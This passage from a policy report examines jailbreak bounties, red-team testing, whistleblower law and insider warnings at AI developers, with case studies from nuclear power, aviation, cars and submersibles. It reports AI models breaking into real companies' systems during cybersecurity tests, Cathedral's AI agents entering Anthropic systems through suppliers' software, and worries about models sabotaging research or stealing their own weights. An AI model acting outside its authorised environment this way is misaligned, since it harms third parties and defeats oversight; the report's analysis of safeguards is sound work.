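| Top payment | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that works on all five test questions | $20,000, adjusted for the quality of the report |
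| Confidentiality | NDA, though participants may mention the programme and their part in it | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and correspondence | Researchers choose when to publish but should give notice |
| Duration | Ongoing | April 23 to June 22, 2026 | Ongoing |

Google pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something to a user's account or data without permission. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce harmful text, and asks people to report those through the product. This makes Google's programme closer to an ordinary software bounty, which may be why researchers have more freedom to publish. There is much more reason to keep a method secret if it gets biological weapons advice out of a model.

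Under OpenAI's terms, only the first person to find a complete jailbreak is guaranteed a reward, and the company decides whether to pay for partial ones. This encourages people to report quickly, but it gives a talented researcher less reason to start if others have a few weeks' lead. The prize is also modest by OpenAI's standards. Digital Applied puts the company's maximum payment for a critical security flaw at $100,000, four times the prize for defeating its biological safeguards.

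Other developers have narrower bounty programmes. Meta's covers privacy and security, including attempts to extract training data, and pays between $500 and $30,000. xAI's explicitly excludes model behaviour, so a researcher could earn up to $20,000 for a flaw in the login page but nothing for showing that the model gives dangerous advice. The institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

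Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results. In an early programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened a later version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. This shows that a clean result from a private programme doesn't prove a product is safe. The comparison can't establish that larger crowds find more, because the two versions differed after the prototype refused too many harmless questions.

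Companies may still prefer a private programme for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that an invitation-only round lets the company respond to each submission promptly. But the company also controls who looks for flaws and, through the NDA, who hears what they found. Outsiders can learn that OpenAI ran a biological bounty in 2026, but they depend on OpenAI for the results.

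A flaw may also go unfixed after someone finds it. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security found flaws in software that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The software follows an open standard that Anthropic introduced, but other companies, including Amazon, wrote much of it. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but not for many of the dozens that the researchers had disclosed privately.

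Publicity may have pushed the developers to act, but researchers often wait to publish a flaw until a fix is ready, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a researcher who accepts a bounty with a strict NDA gives up one of the few ways an outsider can hurry a slow company.

### Cathedral and the rules of Anthropic's bounty

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said it had not reached the model weights, source code or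 customers' conversations with Claude.

Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic accused it of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

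In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days failing to break into the company's own software before turning to a supplier's. This suggests that Anthropic's own defences were good, but also that a determined attacker would have gone round them, as Cathedral did.

A bounty program needs rules so that the company can tell researchers from thieves. Anthropic requires participants to use identifiable email addresses for their accounts, and it pays only for reports detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the flaw. Companies often exclude suppliers' software from their bounties because they can't authorize attacks on another company's systems. But spies looking for model secrets can still attack that software, so a bounty may miss some of the most serious weaknesses.

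The dispute also shows how much power the sponsor has. Anthropic wrote the rules and decides whether a researcher followed them and whether the finding deserves a payment. It had a reason to play down the problem because it was less than a month from selling shares to the public, while Cathedral, which sells security tools to companies and government agencies, had a reason to play it up. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. But neither he nor anyone else outside the two companies, except a court, had the power to settle the dispute.

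A bounty authorises only access that complies with its rules, so researchers who break them risk prosecution or a lawsuit as well as losing the reward. Meta, for example, offers legal safe harbour only to researchers who act in good faith and fully comply with its terms. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A cautious researcher will therefore stay well within the bounty's scope, even when evidence suggests a problem outside it.

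### Who commissions red teams and who sees the results

Red teams get more access to a model than bounty hunters do, often before release. The developer normally chooses the testers and decides what they may see. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used specialist organisations such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Some testers received a version of the model without its usual refusals and could read its written reasoning. OpenAI also showed the British institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards.

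Outside testers get little time with a model before release. At both OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access for any of them was between two and three weeks, with limits on how many questions they could ask the model. Few organisations are qualified to do this testing. METR, which measures what AI models can do, did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline. Both OpenAI and Google say that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to soften its criticism. Government institutes rely on developers for cooperation, though not for money.

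| | Who writes the public account | What outside testers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI has the final say on its own report, after testers check the facts | Results from before release need approval; testers may publish later work on the released model freely |
| Anthropic | Anthropic summarises the main findings | Their own findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| Google | Google has the final say and publishes a short summary | Not specified |

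Review before publication can protect genuine secrets, such as a method for defeating a safeguard. METR has published work on OpenAI's models after a review, and stated that the redactions did not change its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because a tester that couldn't honestly make it could refuse, and readers might notice the omission. This works best when the tester has its own reputation and other sources of money.

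No developer in the index gives outside testers the power to delay a release. Testers can persuade the company to wait, and a damning report close to the launch would be embarrassing to ignore. Internal safety teams don't necessarily have a veto either. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

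The tests also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company had started using the model. Wide internal use is already risky if a model might sabotage research or steal its own weights. Meta reported that it had completed its outside tests before broad internal use, so testing first is evidently practical.

A company may not notice when its own tests uncover something alarming. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Neither Anthropic nor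 the affected companies had noticed the break-ins until that week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records and publishing what it found. But the evidence had been there all along, and a competitor prompted the search. A red team produces far more material than anyone reads, so a company needs people to review the logs as well as to run the attacks.

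Outsiders are even less likely to spot such a problem because they rarely see the logs. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs from the July incidents and complained that its reply left them out. He also said the company had not answered his question about how often models in internal use had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. There may be good reasons to withhold raw logs, which could identify victims or teach attackers, but it is much harder to justify withholding the number of incidents.

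Developers' own policies often don't firmly require them to tell a government what their tests show. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the risk level its own framework treats as unacceptable. Google said only that it "aims" to share such information where that would help safety. State law requires some reports regardless, but a tester who found a problem could not assume that an official would hear of it.

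If a developer ignores a finding, an outside tester who reports it elsewhere risks breaching an NDA and losing access to the next model, usually with no whistleblower law to rely on. Contracts could solve part of this problem by letting testers report any serious danger to a named government agency without asking the developer first. This would still keep the finding from the public and competitors, which is the main purpose of the NDA.

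### Which dangers each instrument can catch

Hotlines, bounties and red teams are less effective the more the danger comes from a company's leaders rather than its product. For example, the four highest-scoring policies protect employees who report a breach of a safety commitment, but that doesn't help once the company has changed the commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest developers have changed theirs, and the index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

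External law varies by state and industry, so the table's last column is only a rough guide. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they assume a frontier AI developer with a reasonably good internal policy.

| Danger | Hotline | Bounty | Red team | External law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product flaw | Good: staff can explain the flaw to people able to fix it that day | Good within the scope: many outsiders can search a released product | Good: testers can search before release, with deeper access | Weak: a flaw often breaks no law, and officials may take months to assess it |
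| Concealed test result | Fair: a colleague may know, but the people who hid the result may influence the investigation | None: outsiders can't see internal tests | Weak: testers know their own results, but an NDA may keep them quiet | Good if the company lied to the public or a regulator, because documents can prove it |
| Broken safety commitment | Fair: leading policies protect the report, but executives may have approved the breach | None: a broken promise is not a flaw in the product | Weak: testers may notice a skipped test but seldom see the decision behind it | Good where the law makes the commitment binding; none if the company has already changed it |
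| Secret project | Weak: few people know, and the recipient may be one of them | None: nobody outside has anything to test | None, unless the company invites testers in | Fair: one insider is enough, but several laws say little about internal use |
| Reckless management decision | Weak: managers already know, so only a route to independent directors adds anything | None: the company has already accepted the flaw | Weak: testers can repeat the warning but can't stop the release | Fair where the law protects reports of serious danger; weak where it requires a violation |

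## Cases from nuclear power, aviation, cars and deep-sea vessels

An internal report does little good once managers know about a danger and have decided to accept it. Case histories can show what happens when an employee they have overruled reports the danger outside the company. Beri and Baker studied 30 such employees to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI.

Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a campaign group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and a fifth of them involve safety violations. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, from the result if every unclear case is counted as a no to the result if every one is counted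 as a yes.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. At least 87 percent had a moral motive. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it. At least two thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which suggests that their hesitation was not the main reason it went on so long.

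Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. Besides large rewards and sanctions, they want to ban retaliation and give witness protection to people threatened with violence. The office should accept anonymous tips, protect its computers, and have enough staff and money to process the tips it receives. It should also publicise itself through press releases and compulsory training, win endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and perhaps advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

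Some of this advice draws more on other research than on the 30 cases. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, and only four sought anonymity, so the cases can't show how well rewards or anonymity work.

Beri and Baker warn that they sampled only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Even an unbiased sample of 30 would be consistent with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The sample also includes at least one whistleblower who arguably did not succeed. David Lochridge warned about OceanGate's submersible, but his complaint changed nothing before the vessel imploded, and he is famous because the implosion killed five people.

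### Millstone: a practice the regulator had already seen

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed a problem with how the company refuelled Unit 1 of its Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, so workers move it from the reactor to a pool of cooled water. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only part of the core, after the fuel had cooled for a set time. But they routinely moved all of it, and sometimes started early. If the pool's cooling had then failed, the water would have heated up faster than the analysis assumed.

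Galatis began by reporting this inside the company. Later that year Congress amended the nuclear whistleblower law to protect employees who tell only their employer. That gave him a clearer claim if the company punished him, but it did not require the company to fix the pool. According to TIME's *NUCLEAR WARRIORS*, two memos to a company manager in March 1994 backed Galatis, criticised the company for taking so long to respond and suggested rewarding him. The company set up another task force but left the cooling system unchanged. In *a serious accident is not just likely but inevitable*, the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear describes several years of harassment and intimidation.

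The NRC's investigators started looking into the refuelling in 1994. In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group turned to an NRC rule that lets anyone petition the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. Petitioners did not need to have suffered retaliation, and the agency had to respond. According to the NRC, the petition accused the company of making false statements and of planning to keep operating unsafely instead of complying with its licence. An NRC staff paper (1996) records that the agency's inspector general opened an inquiry after the petition arrived.

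The chairman of the NRC (1995) told Senator Joseph Lieberman that, according to the inquiry, the agency's regional staff had known the plant was moving its whole core but had not realised that this conflicted with the plant's safety analysis. TIME reports that the NRC's project manager for the unit, at headquarters, had also always known about the practice but learned only in June 1993 that it was a problem. Galatis's contribution was therefore to compare what the plant did with what its documents allowed, which the regulator could have done itself.

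In November 1995 the NRC (1995) amended the licence to permit the practice and required new safeguards. By then the inquiry had raised broader doubts about whether Millstone matched its own safety documents. All three reactors were shut by the spring of 1996 and needed the NRC's permission to restart. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and Unit 1 never ran again. The NRC also ordered the company to pay for independent oversight of how it treated employees who raised concerns.

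The NRC eventually cited four violations over the refuelling and found that the company had acted in "careless disregard" of the rules. The company had also twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information, according to the NRC's enforcement letter. But the NRC concluded that the violations had no safety significance, because the plant had always preserved its safety margins.

Galatis reported before anyone was hurt, but the danger may have been small. The NRC judged that it was, though it had some interest in doing so because it had overlooked the practice for years. Even by the NRC's account, his report improved safety beyond Millstone. The NRC said a review of other plants found that fifteen reactors at nine sites had to change their licences or practices. That was about one in seven of the reactors then operating in the United States.

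### The Boeing 737 MAX: a question that stayed inside the company

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether the MCAS software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. A House of Representatives committee, which published its findings in 2020, also learned of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. That delay was long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Several Boeing employees whose job included checking safety on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA.

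An engineer who went to the FAA at that point would have taken a legal risk. AIR21 did not yet clearly cover manufacturers' staff, and a dispute over how many sensors a system needs is not obviously the kind of fraud that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. It is unclear how much this mattered, because the record doesn't show that any engineer wanted to go to the FAA but held back out of fear.

The best-known warning from before the crashes concerned a different problem, mistakes by exhausted factory workers. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, reported these mistakes to the head of the 737 programme and urged him to pause production. The programme head understood the report and had the power to order a halt, but the factory kept going. Pierson retired that summer. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board, and later to federal agencies.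 Official investigators have not blamed factory errors for the crashes, although Pierson thinks they should have examined the factory more closely.

After the first crash, the FAA no longer needed a whistleblower to tell it that MCAS was dangerous. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency could have grounded every American 737 MAX, but it let them fly while Boeing rewrote the software, relying on a notice that told pilots how to respond. It grounded them on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries.

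Of the four cases, this one most challenges the hope that better whistleblower laws would prevent disasters. An earlier report might have led to a design change before the aircraft entered service, when it would have been cheaper and no airline was waiting to fly. But by December 2018 the regulator had the information, expertise and legal power to act, and it still accepted a risk it had measured.

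In December 2020, Congress extended AIR21 to manufacturers, which gave people like the engineer and Pierson a claim if Boeing punished them for reporting a violation. The extension did not help employees whose employer neither acted on their warning nor punished them for it.

### Hyundai and Kia: a safety report that paid

In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington to see the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. According to Posky (2021), in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*, he brought an internal report from Hyundai's quality control team. He told the agency that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engine, which could seize and catch fire.

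Congress had created the reward programme for car safety only months earlier (Claims Journal, 2021). NHTSA had not yet written rules for it or paid anyone, so Kim could have known that a reward was possible but could not have counted on one. American protection against retaliation did little for him because his employer was in South Korea. Hyundai fired him that November for leaking confidential information and filed a criminal complaint. South Korean officials ordered the company to take him back, and it later dropped the complaint.

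NHTSA opened formal inquiries in 2017. In November 2020 it concluded that Hyundai and Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information about the engines. The companies agreed to penalties of $210 million and, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021), to substantial organisational changes. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim the maximum share of 30 percent.

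Kim received $24.3 million, which was 30 percent of the $81 million that the companies paid in cash. The award did not count the money they had to spend on safety measures or would owe only if they broke the agreement, so it came to less than 12 percent of the headline penalty. A drawback of this rule is that whistleblowers receive less when regulators make companies spend money on safety instead of paying it as a fine.

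Kim reported after engines had begun failing and Hyundai had made a first, smaller recall in 2015, but early enough to help many drivers whose engines had not yet failed. It also helped that he had a document from the company's own experts, and that the agency he reported to could force a recall and employed engineers who investigate car defects. Because the law required companies to recall defective cars promptly and report defects accurately, the case could end in a penalty large enough to fund an award.

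It is not yet clear whether others will follow Kim. NHTSA did not finalise the programme's rules until December 2024, nine years after Congress created the programme, according to Mayer Brown (2024). NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page lists only Kim's award. That award shows that a state can pay for safety information, but not whether the offer brings people forward.

### OceanGate: a warning that reached the wrong agency

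OceanGate, a company near Seattle, built a submersible called Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. David Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations. The table draws on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) and on emails released by OSHA (2018).

| Date | What happened | Which law applied and what it changed |
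|---|---|---|
| January 18 to 23, 2018 | Lochridge lists 26 items that need correction or attention, and argues for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fires him | The Seaman's Protection Act protects seamen who report a safety violation to a federal agency, or are about to. He had told only his employer, so his claim was uncertain |
| February 6 | He complains to OSHA and attaches his report | The act let OSHA investigate his dismissal but gave it no power over the vessel |
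| February 26 | OSHA accepts the case and emails the Coast Guard, which never receives the message | The Coast Guard enforced the safety rules for vessels, so the warning had not reached the agency that could use them |
| June 25 | OceanGate sues him, partly for giving confidential information to OSHA | Washington State had no law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. A court had struck one down in 2015, and a new one came in 2021 |
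| August 29 | OSHA's investigator tells him that he has not actively started on the case | The act allows 60 days for an investigation, and 204 had passed |
| December 13 | OSHA closes the case after the two sides settle | OSHA had to approve the settlement, and insisted on a clause that left him free to give evidence to the government |
| June 18, 2023 | Titan implodes, killing all five people on board | No authority had certified or inspected it |

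In his first email to OSHA, Lochridge warned that the manufacturer had certified the submersible's window to a depth of only 1,000 metres, and that OceanGate planned to take it to 4,000 metres with passengers who did not know of his concerns. But OSHA's whistleblower staff investigate dismissals. The investigator first asked whether a man who worked on submersibles counted as a "seaman", and settling that took until late February.

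In March the investigator told Lochridge that the Coast Guard knew about his complaint. Lochridge had no reason to doubt this and never contacted the Coast Guard himself. Years later, a forensic search found that the email had not arrived, although other messages from OSHA to the same person had. The case appeared as "open" and then as "settled" in spreadsheets that OSHA sent in August 2019, but nobody at the Coast Guard acted on them.

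In March 2018 OceanGate asked Lochridge to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards its legal costs, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. The federal immunity for people who give trade secrets to the government might have helped him, but OceanGate's lawsuit also accused him of breaking a contract, which the immunity may not cover. Even if it did, he would have had to pay a lawyer to argue the point. The act also allowed him to take his own claim to federal court after 210 days, but that would have meant a second lawsuit.

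OSHA's investigator had recognised OceanGate's lawsuit as a warning sign of intimidation, but he had a backlog. Lochridge later testified that 11 cases were still ahead of his eight months after he complained (Fortune, 2024). He and his wife then gave up, and he said that neither side gave the other anything in the settlement.

The Coast Guard's investigators called this a missed opportunity. They thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans. That is plausible, because American rules required a certificate for any submersible carrying even one passenger for hire, and OceanGate had none. But it is far from certain, because OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" to avoid those rules, and dived in international waters. The Coast Guard also had no design standards for submersibles and few people who understood submersibles.

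The hull that Lochridge had criticised did not kill anyone either. OceanGate retired it in 2019 because of an internal objection. That spring the company's director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, so the chief executive, Stockton Rush, had to order more test dives. In May a pilot shone a torch behind the lining and found a crack in the carbon fibre. Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within weeks, but the engineer objected, and the company scrapped the hull. It did not tell customers or the authorities about the crack.

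The engineer had done more than the law to stop that hull, because Rush wanted his approval before going ahead, but that check did not last. OceanGate built a second carbon-fibre hull and took it to the Titanic after 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang, and the sensor readings changed afterwards. A contractor who raised this and other concerns was told she had "a bad attitude", and the company sent her home early. By 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering.

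The Coast Guard and OSHA have since fixed the simplest fault by having OSHA send these complaints to a shared inbox that duty staff monitor around the clock. The investigators also recommended a formal agreement on what happens when the Coast Guard needs to intervene immediately while OSHA is still investigating a dismissal, so that the Coast Guard could address the safety concern before the employment dispute is resolved.

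### What the four cases have in common

| | Millstone | 737 MAX | Hyundai and Kia | OceanGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the report come before the harm? | Yes, though the NRC judged the danger small | Yes, but only inside Boeing | Only partly: engines were already failing | Yes, by five years, about an earlier hull |
| Did the recipient understand it? | NRC staff knew the practice but missed the violation | Boeing's managers had the warnings; the FAA understood the risk by December 2018 | Yes | OSHA understood the dismissal; the Coast Guard never got the warning |
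| Who could order a halt? | The NRC, which kept the plant shut | Boeing, or the FAA, which waited for a second crash | NHTSA could force a recall | OceanGate, and probably the Coast Guard |
| Did legal protection matter? | It existed, but did not prevent alleged harassment | Probably little | South Korean authorities helped him more than US law | It failed him |
| Did money matter? | No reward existed | No reward existed | Perhaps: the programme was new and untested | No reward existed |

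Protection from retaliation did not decide the outcome in any of the four cases. That is partly because we know of these cases through people who spoke up despite the risk, while colleagues whom a better law might have persuaded to speak don't appear in the record. For the people who did speak, the main difference was whether the report reached an agency with expertise, a rule to enforce and the will to enforce it. Galatis and Kim eventually found such an agency, but Lochridge never did. The FAA had the expertise and a rule, but not the will to enforce it.

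Regulators could act most easily on the clearest violations. The NRC could compare Millstone's refuelling with the plant's licence, and NHTSA could compare the dates of Hyundai's recalls with the dates when the company learned of the defect. In the other two cases, Lochridge and the Boeing engineer were asking for more caution about unfamiliar designs, which somebody had to judge before they failed. Anyone who objects to a dangerous project early enough to make a difference is also warning about something that has not yet gone wrong.

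Two of the warnings also concerned problems other than the ones that later killed people. Pierson wrote about factory work, and Lochridge wrote mostly about a hull that OceanGate later scrapped. Each had still correctly seen that his company was putting its schedule ahead of safety, and an investigation of the complaint might have uncovered the fatal problems too. But a regulator who checked only the specific complaint, found it fixed and closed the file could have missed the danger.

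### How ordinary complaints end

Most retaliation complaints never reach a congressional hearing or a magazine cover. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined OSHA's whistleblower programme in 2009. By OSHA's figures, about a fifth of the complaints it closed in fiscal 2007 ended in the whistleblower's favour. Nearly all of those were settlements, and OSHA upheld only about one in a hundred of all the complaints it closed. Most of the rest were dismissed or withdrawn.

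These figures are old and cover every kind of complaint OSHA handles. Most of those complaints concern everyday workplace hazards and fall under a law with a stricter test than the nuclear and aviation statutes. The low success rate does not prove that OSHA is too harsh, since some complaints are weak or filed too late. Still, orders in a complainant's favour are rare and successful complaints usually end in a settlement, so an engineer cannot count on the law to get her job back.

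A settlement is also not always a success for the whistleblower. Lochridge received nothing, and no investigator had tested his claim, but OSHA's records list his case as "Settled Other", so a table of outcomes would count it as a success.

OSHA is also slow. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general found that its investigations took about nine months on average, while the statutes mostly allow one to three. Appeals take much longer. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager who is also among Beri and Baker's cases, complained in January 2017 that the company had retaliated against him for reporting defects in another aircraft, the 787. He died in March 2024, before his case had received a full hearing.

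The Seaman's Protection Act, which failed Lochridge, has worked for others. A ship's officer at Maersk Line, Limited reported safety problems to the Coast Guard, and the company suspended and then fired him. OSHA found that this broke the act, according to ISHN's *Whisleblower probe finds cargo firm retaliated against seaman who reported safety concerns* (2023). He complained in June 2021, and two years later, in July 2023, OSHA ordered the company to pay more than $700,000, according to the OSHA letter reproduced in *Maersk Line, Limited Receives OSHA Beat-Down!* (2023). Unlike Lochridge, he had gone to the Coast Guard himself, so the act clearly covered his report, and it reached people who understood ships.

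In a typical year, the NRC receives a few hundred allegations from plant workers, contractors and the public, and it assesses each for its importance to safety, whether or not anyone has suffered retaliation. It often asks the plant's owner to investigate and then checks the answer, which saves inspectors' time but returns the concern to the company the worker bypassed. A nuclear worker's retaliation complaint may wait in the same kind of queue at the Labor Department as Lochridge's did, but the NRC can assess her safety warning in the meantime.

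## How insiders at AI companies have raised alarms

When OpenAI employees began to warn about their company in 2024, the United States had no agency that assessed concerns about AI the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses concerns about reactors. Most insiders who have raised alarms since then have resigned, gone to the press, or both. The clearest use of a whistleblower law was a complaint to the SEC about contracts rather than a dangerous model.

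### Exit contracts, an open letter and the SEC complaint

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In May 2024 he resigned and publicly complained that the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

The same month, journalists revealed the contracts that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even if they used only public facts.

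Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, so Kokotajlo did not lose the money. Publicity protected him more than the law did. The episode doesn't show how many employees who left earlier had signed and then kept quiet about a danger.

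Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people trying to publish research about AI risks, according to Fortune (2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. That is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Its signatories accepted that employees should use such a process first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. They considered ordinary whistleblower laws inadequate because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

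A month later, The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower award and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

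The complaint fell under Rule 21F-17, which the SEC had already enforced against other companies over the wording of their contracts, so the whistleblowers didn't need to show that any model was dangerous. The SEC doesn't appear to have imposed a penalty, although it can investigate for years without disclosing it.

In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, another former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the allegation alongside the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on policy. Balaji's choice of a newspaper is easy to understand, because copyright owners usually enforce their rights through their own lawsuits, and a regulator would have had little use for his information.

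### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had raised this objection and her concerns about child safety internally. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies this.

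Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this serves as a warning to everyone still at the company. The timing is suspicious, and under the contributing-factor test it might be enough to require the employer to justify the dismissal. But the timing would look the same to an outsider if OpenAI's account were true. Without a court's findings or the company's internal records, the case is weak evidence of retaliation, though it could still frighten the employee's former colleagues.

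She might also have had no whistleblower claim, whatever OpenAI's motive was. SB 53 had just taken effect, and its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a chatbot that exposes children to sexual content. She would probably have needed to argue that the launch broke some other law.

More departures followed in February, when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week, some with public farewells, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". Another wrote an opinion article for The New York Times. Their reasons for leaving varied. An investigator can check very little in a public letter about the state of the world.

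### Alex Turner's 25 pages

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after trying to change a contract that Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. According to Turner, the deal had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive.

Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy executives. Turner later testified that they never finished evaluating it and that Google signed the deal while they waited, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). If his account is right, the internal channel partly worked, since his warning reached the head of the laboratory and people with relevant expertise. But nothing obliged Google to delay signing until they had answered him.

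### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a social media post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within about two days.

Gizmodo notes that Coxon himself acknowledged he was not claiming to have uncovered a secret. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the companies' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure they are under. Researchers see the hazards, he argued, but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

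A former Anthropic employee told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. His warning is more credible in one way because he passed up an easy accusation, but he also had no specific act for a regulator to investigate.

Two current employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning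 that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

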